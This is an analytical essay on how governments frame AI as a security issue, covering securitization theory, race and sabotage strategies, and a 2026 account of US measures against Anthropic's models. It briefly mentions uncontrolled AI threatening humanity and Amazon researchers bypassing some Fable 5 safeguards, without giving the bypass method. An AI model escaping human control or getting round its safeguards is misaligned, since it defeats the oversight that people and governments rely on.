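| Rivals' AI as a threat to the nation | One state, or a group of states such as "the free world" | Another state's AI, or AI in the hands of terrorists | Export controls, secrecy, sabotage, or a faster programme at home |
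| AI as a risk to be managed | People and institutions that use AI or depend on it | Flaws in how companies build, test and use it | Tests, reporting duties, inspections and safety margins |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found all three framings in American texts. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. A commission that advised the president and Congress on AI and national security mentioned China 696 times. In his executive order of October 2023, President Joe Biden mostly treated AI as a risk to manage, and required developers of very powerful models to report how they trained and tested them.

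### National security can justify restricting AI or speeding it up

Measures that a government adopts for its own national security can also make other countries safer. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If the US government made AI companies guard their weights better because it feared Chinese theft, the same precautions would also keep terrorists from stealing them, which would make other countries safer too. A rule against models that help people design biological weapons would have a similar effect.

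The same fear of China can lead a government to build dangerous AI sooner. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. If other states thought the programme might succeed, they would have a reason to speed up their own work, or even to attack its data centres first.

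Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object matters less than which danger a government has in mind and what it does about it. That seems right, since the prime minister in the invented example of the water shortage could say that the capital must survive and then either ration water or invade the country upstream.

### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

*Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of the state. A security claim at this level can organize many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated a civil war in Angola and elections in Italy as parts of a single struggle. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups, because these easily come to see one another as threats. It is harder to find an audience for a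 claim on behalf of all humanity, because humanity has no parliament that could pass an emergency decree.

In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that states' security policy should protect humanity as a whole. Armies and deterrence can protect one state from another, but they don't help against a danger that would kill everyone. If an AI that nobody controls wipes out humanity, Americans will die whether an American or a Chinese company built it. Beating China in AI might protect Americans from China, but rushing to do so could make human extinction more likely.

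In his dissertation, Sears asked why states so seldom act on this reasoning. Nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so the great powers have to agree, and macrosecuritization fails when governments fear each other more than the danger they share. In his theory, whether the great powers agree depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threats they face.

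One of Sears's cases is the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take charge of all dangerous atomic work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. All of Sears's conditions were unfavourable. Only one side had the bomb, the American officials who wanted to keep it had more influence than the scientists who had asked for international control, and the two governments distrusted each other. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

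The Biological Weapons Convention, Sears's case from 1968 to 1972, went better. President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear weapons and might spread to its enemies. The convention then banned them for its members, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly enlarging its programme after signing.

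Sears's remaining case is AI since 2014, which looks more like the atomic bomb than like biological weapons. The United States and China both expect AI to be extremely useful to their militaries and economies, and neither can be sure who will be ahead in five years.

Sears's theory is hard to test, however, because its cause and effect are difficult to observe separately. He counts macrosecuritization as a failure if states don't do enough to reduce the danger, and a government that puts its own power first will usually do too little. Leaders may also talk about national survival because they already distrust each other, in which case the talk is more a symptom than a cause. Stalin, for example, would probably have wanted a bomb however the Americans had described the danger.

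What states must give up seems to matter at least as much as how the threat is framed. Ozone depletion endangered everyone, and in 1987 governments agreed through an ordinary treaty to cut the chemicals causing it. Industry was developing substitutes, so the agreement didn't require any great power to give up something it thought it needed to survive.

### How dangerous technologies become permanent

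*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to explain why states that can't agree on a new technology early may find it even harder later. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how much of a threat it was. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time the danger was widely understood, countries had built alliances and military plans around nuclear weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know how much control it needs.

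The article's other explanation is that many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4%, but over a century the risk is about 63%. Present leaders get most of the benefit and leave most of the danger to later generations, so each may decide to keep the weapons.

AI companies could face a similar temptation with each more powerful model if it earns a lot of money and adds only a small chance of disaster. But AI may differ from nuclear weapons, which remain dangerous for as long as they exist. Some people expect that if we learn to control superintelligent AI once, most of the danger will be over. On that view, AI is closer to one large gamble than to a small one that every generation repeats.

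Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, adds that uncertainty and unequal capabilities make it hard for states to agree on a technology while it is new. Both problems ease with time, but states also become more locked in to the technology. If this is right, governments may have only a short period in which they know enough to agree and aren't yet too dependent on the technology to do so.

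### Who gets to speak for humanity

Even a successful macrosecuritization could go badly. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome Sears's attempt to think clearly about security for everyone, but warn that it could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Carl Schmitt similarly wrote that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have often excluded those they called savages. Whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it gains a lot of power.

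The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 illustrates the danger that Hobson and Corry describe. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. An AI treaty could likewise leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few American and Chinese companies. But the 1968 treaty probably also kept many countries from getting the bomb, which made people outside the five safer too. The danger is therefore a better reason to ask who writes the rules than to have no rules.

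### The case for putting the nation first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made one of the best-known arguments for presenting AI as a national-security threat in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he thought the survival of "the free world" would be at stake in the race with China. He predicted that the US would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government used security powers over AI models in 2026.

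Aschenbrenner also took the danger to humanity seriously. He thought that nobody yet knew how to control AI much smarter than people, but that researchers could solve the problem if they had time. He argued that a country could spend an extra six months on safety if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two. This is his best argument, because a government is unlikely to slow down on its own if it thinks a rival is about to overtake it.

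But a government probably would not use its lead this way. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, yet the Manhattan Project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In the late 1950s many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. A government that has told voters that losing the race means losing their freedom will find it hard to announce a pause. Aschenbrenner dismissed pausing AI development with very little argument.

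*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a more careful case, counting rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as threats to the nation. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. If one country loses control of a powerful AI, every other country is in danger, so each government has a selfish reason to prevent that anywhere. Governments already have spies, armies and export controls, so nobody has to create a world authority first.

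"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China could watch the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the technology. The paper argues that the great powers are instead moving towards "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each state threatens to sabotage the others' AI projects to deter them from seeking dominance. The methods range from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Under the paper's strategy, states would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

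One worry is that rivalry could make officials accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because countries couldn't check whether their rivals were obeying it. But their plan also requires states to know a lot about one another's projects. If the United States can see enough of a Chinese project to know when to sabotage it, it might see enough to check whether China is obeying a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that spies don't need the other side's permission, and that a treaty without the threat of force is worthless. That is reasonable, but it makes sabotage look more like a way to enforce a treaty than a replacement for one. Sabotage is also among the most extraordinary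 measures a state can take, and a country that loses a data centre might retaliate against something else.

### Security as an argument against rules

In Wæver's theory, a leader who names a threat claims that the state may set aside the usual rules. AI companies have used a similar argument to ask for relief from government rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In March 2025, for example, Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI warned that state laws could weaken national security.

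Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where officials dropped a plan in 2023 to license all generative AI services before release but kept security assessments and strict content rules. He admits that the evidence about the officials' motives is more circumstantial because Chinese policymaking is opaque.

His main reply is that technological leads don't last. By one measure, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that good rules can help innovation, and that a race without rules leaves every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

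The claim about leads is probably the most important. A gap on a test can shrink because the best models already answer most of the questions correctly. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter much more than in most industries. But a lead that short would leave little time for safety work, so this reply to Abiri creates a problem for Aschenbrenner.

It is less clear that talk of national security causes deregulation. Companies usually dislike regulation, and they may cite China because it is a more acceptable reason than profit. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Citing China also doesn't always work. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters presented as necessary to beat China. The Senate removed it by 99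 votes to 1. Critics who stress the role of the audience would call this a failed securitizing move, because the Senate was an audience with the power to reject it and did.

### Managing AI as a risk

In 2012 Olaf Corry introduced the idea of riskification, which means treating an issue as a lasting risk to manage by precaution instead of an imminent threat to defend against. A risk in this sense is a set of conditions that could lead to harm later, so people respond by trying to change those conditions.

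If the prime minister treats the water shortage as a risk, she assumes dry years will come, repairs the pipes, and keeps the reservoir at least a third full. She can do this without an enemy or an emergency decree, but she has to keep doing it indefinitely.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend this approach for AI. Rival countries can agree more easily on standards that don't name either of them as the enemy, and officials can gradually make the work part of ordinary politics. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that the approach may make people feel permanently unsafe. Hobson and Corry add that precaution can spread without limit. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a world with sufficiently dangerous technologies might need surveillance of nearly everyone.

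Risk management has worked very well in aviation, where investigators study each crash and regulators change the rules. This approach depends on society surviving the accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that there may be only one chance to keep control of AI that rapidly improves itself. Risk management might be enough if smaller failures come first and people take them seriously, but not if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover. Floyd's requirement that the evidence support a threat has the same problem, because the most convincing evidence might arrive too late.

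The line between risk management and emergency powers is also less clear than it sounds. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that the reporting duties in Biden's order could easily belong to normal politics, as similar duties do for drugs and aircraft. But Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents special powers over industry. They also think that registering and controlling every very capable AI system would probably require securitizing AI first, although governments license nuclear reactors and new medicines under ordinary law.

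### What counting words can and can't show

Researchers studying how people frame AI have mostly looked at documents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 texts by American officials, experts and journalists, and labelled passages by theme. In the national security commission's report, 10.7% of the labels concerned military matters and 3.3% concerned regulation. In Biden's order, 1.6% concerned military matters and 20.3% concerned regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes how it describes AI.

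That is plausible, but a commission on national security will naturally write about the military. The president may also matter, since most of the threat-centred texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-centred ones from Biden's. These explanations are hard to separate with only 25 texts, which the researchers chose themselves. An organization concerned with global catastrophic risks funded the work and employs both researchers.

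*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It measures which words tend to appear within 15 words of each other. On its scale, 0 means two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

| | Word most closely linked to "safety" | Score | Guo and Zhang's interpretation |
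|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | AI is a product that officials must certify |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | AI is a system that engineers must make reliable |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | AI is infrastructure that must not disturb social order |

They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, so agreeing on "AI safety" may mean less than it seems. The European result looks fairly solid, because "health" appears 83 times in the texts. The American result is much weaker, because the published counts suggest that "robustness" appeared only once, right next to "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so part of the difference may come from the language. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

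Guo and Zhang go too far when they say that technical adjustments can't overcome these differences. The United States and the Soviet Union had deep political disagreements, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles, partly because each could count the other's launchers. Governments that mean different things by "safety" might likewise agree on something they can count, such as advanced chips.

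### Warnings from the people who build it

Politicians and officials usually make the securitizing moves in the Copenhagen School's examples. With AI, scientists and companies were the first to give warnings, and some of those companies are building the technology they warn about. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The school's 1998 book includes industry among its "functional actors", who strongly affect a security issue without speaking for whatever is in danger. It gives the example of a polluting company, which would normally want people to worry less about pollution.

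AI companies may warn about AI because a warning advertises how powerful their products are, and because strict rules might keep out smaller competitors. These motives can't fully explain the warnings, since Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he didn't co-found OpenAI until that December. He could sincerely fear AI and still build it if he thought that somebody would build it anyway and that careful people should get there first. Aschenbrenner makes much the same argument about the United States.

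Company leaders also change the referent object to suit the audience. Two months after the statement on extinction, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to US national security within two to three years, and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri reports that by March 2025 OpenAI was telling the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The government had asked for advice on keeping America dominant, so the company was partly answering in the government's own terms.

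Companies can't declare an emergency, so they need governments to act on their warnings. Governments depend on the companies, which know more than anyone about their own unreleased models. Bigo described the same problem with intelligence agencies, whose claims outsiders find hard to check. Officials can test the models themselves or pay independent experts to do it. Until they do, a warning is more believable if acting on it would cost the company money than if it comes with a request for fewer rules.

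## How the US government used security powers over AI models

President Biden used the Defense Production Act only to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump ended that requirement on the day he returned to office. In 2026, his administration used much stronger powers, mostly against one company, Anthropic.

### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in late 2025 to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was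 not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

On 24 February 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the military can't safely use Claude and the second implies that it can't do without it.

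Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, writing that the company was putting American lives at risk and national security "in JEOPARDY". Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal label on 3 March, under a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. The next morning, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

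On 27 August the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check." The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and it had since backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it.

The government won a separate case a month later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems under a different law, from 2018. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. In April the same court had refused to suspend the supply-chain risk label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports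 that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war.

The two rulings are less contradictory than they look, since the California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court widened what can count as a supply chain risk. The wider definition matters because this dispute began over contract terms.

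### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. The government responded with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

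Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, would make these decisions. The criteria are secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

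On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the treasury secretary about this (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

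On Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including many foreigners living in the United States and some of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

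Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials separately told Anthropic about the bypass. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

### Eighteen days

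More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had skipped a consultation that the law required.

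Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the lawsuit did not settle whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

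It isn't clear exactly what the government demanded in return. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report only that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it built a new filter that stops the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

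On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The government cleared a wider release in July.

### Secret rules and a signed accord

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can safely refuse to take part. The think tank worries that a president could secretly give a favoured company or party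 early access to a powerful model and deny it to a rival. Adam Conner, who wrote the piece, said in October that the framework was still secret (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The think tank is critical of Trump and gives no example of such favouritism. But OpenAI wanted to release a model widely and waited until the government agreed, which supports the central claim.

Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord is closer to ordinary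 risk management than the June letter was, though Congress has no part in it.

The NSA's role also grew in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

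The two companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. VandeHei also reports, in the article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. If that is accurate, the licensing is much less hypothetical than the June order's wording suggests.

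### Was the June letter securitization?

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June measures were part of the securitization of AI and that they moved the question of who may use advanced models out of open politics and into a small circle of security officials. But RUSI defines securitization as presenting something as an existential threat, and Lutnick doesn't claim in the published parts of his letter that anyone's survival was at stake. He also sent the letter privately, and the public learned of it from Anthropic.

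The Copenhagen School could reply that Lutnick was relying on an old argument. Export control law already lets officials restrict dangerous technology without making a new public case each time, just as they can fund secret military programs without one. The school could also point to Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. On that reading, Anthropic helped make the securitizing move, and the government responded with a measure Anthropic hadn't asked for.

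There is little sign that anyone outside the government believed Lutnick's claim. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it within hours because the letter threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic therefore recognized Lutnick's authority without believing him, which is enough for securitization in Wæver and Vuori's version of the theory.

It is harder to find anyone who could have refused beforehand. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licences. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that this kind of letter doesn't need those departments' formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). Balzacq's "enabling audience" would probably be people inside the administration.

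Whether Lutnick broke a rule or stretched one depends on what counts as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use Fable 5 counts as a release, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on millions of those answers. The article answers that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

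In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible. Without a court ruling, the safest description seems to be that Commerce stretched an existing power a long way. Whether this was securitization remains open under the 1998 book's stricter standard. The case does meet Floyd's 2016 test, because officials identified a threat, changed what they did and gave the threat as their reason.

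The Paris School's account fits the events after the letter better than the letter itself. Secret tests, lists of trusted partners and rules based on nationality are the kind of routine sorting Bigo describes, and outsiders can't check the results. But security professionals don't seem to have started the process. A rival company reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5, a cabinet secretary signed the letter, and the AI companies told the NSA about their progress on encryption. The export control bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That might suggest an agency looking for work, as some did in the 1990s, but no public evidence connects the request to AI models.

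Critics of emergency politics have the most to object to, because Lutnick took a product away from its users worldwide with a private letter and little explanation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Still, Lutnick was much more constrained than Schmitt's sovereign, who can suspend the law. Lutnick cited a statute, could be sued, and gave way in 18 days.

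### The government's case

Kessler told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He didn't give details, but the best argument for acting starts with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with safeguards added, and somebody had got past one of them. On that Friday nobody could be certain how serious the problem was, and anyone who used the model to find flaws in a bank's software over the weekend would still know about them on Monday. Export controls could be imposed quickly, and Commerce lifted them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

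This is a reasonable case for a short pause but a poor one for a rule about nationality, because the bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy. Anthropic also reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government has not published any evidence against the claim.

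The letter seems to meet only some of Floyd's conditions for just securitization. Mythos-level hacking may well have been a real danger, but the public evidence doesn't show that this bypass enabled such hacking. The letter also seems to fail her necessity condition, because Commerce could have asked Anthropic to block the technique and restricted the models only if it refused or failed. Secret evidence could change this judgement. Commerce did much better on her conditions for ending securitization, since Lutnick withdrew the controls soon after the fix and announced the withdrawal on X. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post.

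### What expanded and what ended

The June controls were a short emergency, but the government's role in releasing AI models kept growing after they ended.

| Power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties under the Defense Production Act (2023) | Ended in January 2025 |
| Federal ban on Anthropic, and the label under the sabotage law | A district court ruled against them in August |
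| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems under the 2018 law | Upheld on appeal in September |
| Export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn after 18 days, but Commerce still claims the power |
| Government access to models before release | Becoming routine, under unpublished rules |

The threat of controls remained after the government withdrew them. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. Trump reportedly said in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, but his lawyers kept defending the supply chain label in court.

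Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the work that the June order gave to each agency. These are the main additions:

| Agency | New task |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decide which models are "covered", using classified tests |
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for software flaws, and help design the framework for early access |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Order stronger defences for civilian agencies, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI security tools |
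| Justice Department | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |

The order provided no new money, so some of these tasks may remain small. On 5 June Trump also told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The agencies therefore have a growing interest in the technology they are helping to control.

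Six months is much too short to tell whether any of this will last. After six months, the Covid-19 powers looked more lasting than they were, and Frontex looked much less important than it became. The American record also covers only one administration, which had a long-running quarrel with the company it treated most harshly. A different president might publish the framework, abandon it or make it compulsory. The reasons emergency measures persist elsewhere, such as secrecy and officials' fear of blame, are certainly present here, but they make persistence likely at most.

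### Would a review agency do better?

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create an independent agency to review AI models. The agency would normally have 30 days to examine an advanced model before release. If someone reported an urgent danger later, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to publish unclassified findings and give written reasons within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Courts could review its decisions.

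The agency would also have milder remedies than a shutdown. Rasser suggests a fix and some monitoring for a narrow bypass, which is roughly the outcome Anthropic and the government reached after 18 days. Under such a law, most of the world might never have lost access to Fable 5.

One worry is that AI companies would capture the agency. Rasser answers that the present system is easier to capture, since a rival's private report to a cabinet secretary reportedly set off the shutdown. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public funding instead of industry fees, and an expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider the law. These protections are sensible, but fixed terms only help if courts let Congress protect the leaders from dismissal. The agency would also need many more staff than the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, which has about 30.

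The agency would not necessarily reduce the government's security powers. A compulsory 30-day review of every advanced model is a larger power than a letter about two models, even if officials use it more carefully. Like France's anti-terrorism law of 2017, the review could make an emergency power milder but permanent. An agency whose job is to find dangerous models will also have a reason to keep finding them. The European Union's AI Office can already demand access to models and test them, but under a published law. RUSI notes that the American system differs by using a secret threshold.

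Even so, Rasser's proposal would probably restrain officials better than the present arrangement. Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the controls were legal because Commerce lifted them first. The government could do the same with later models. A duty to publish findings, even after an order has ended, would at least give Congress and the courts something to examine.
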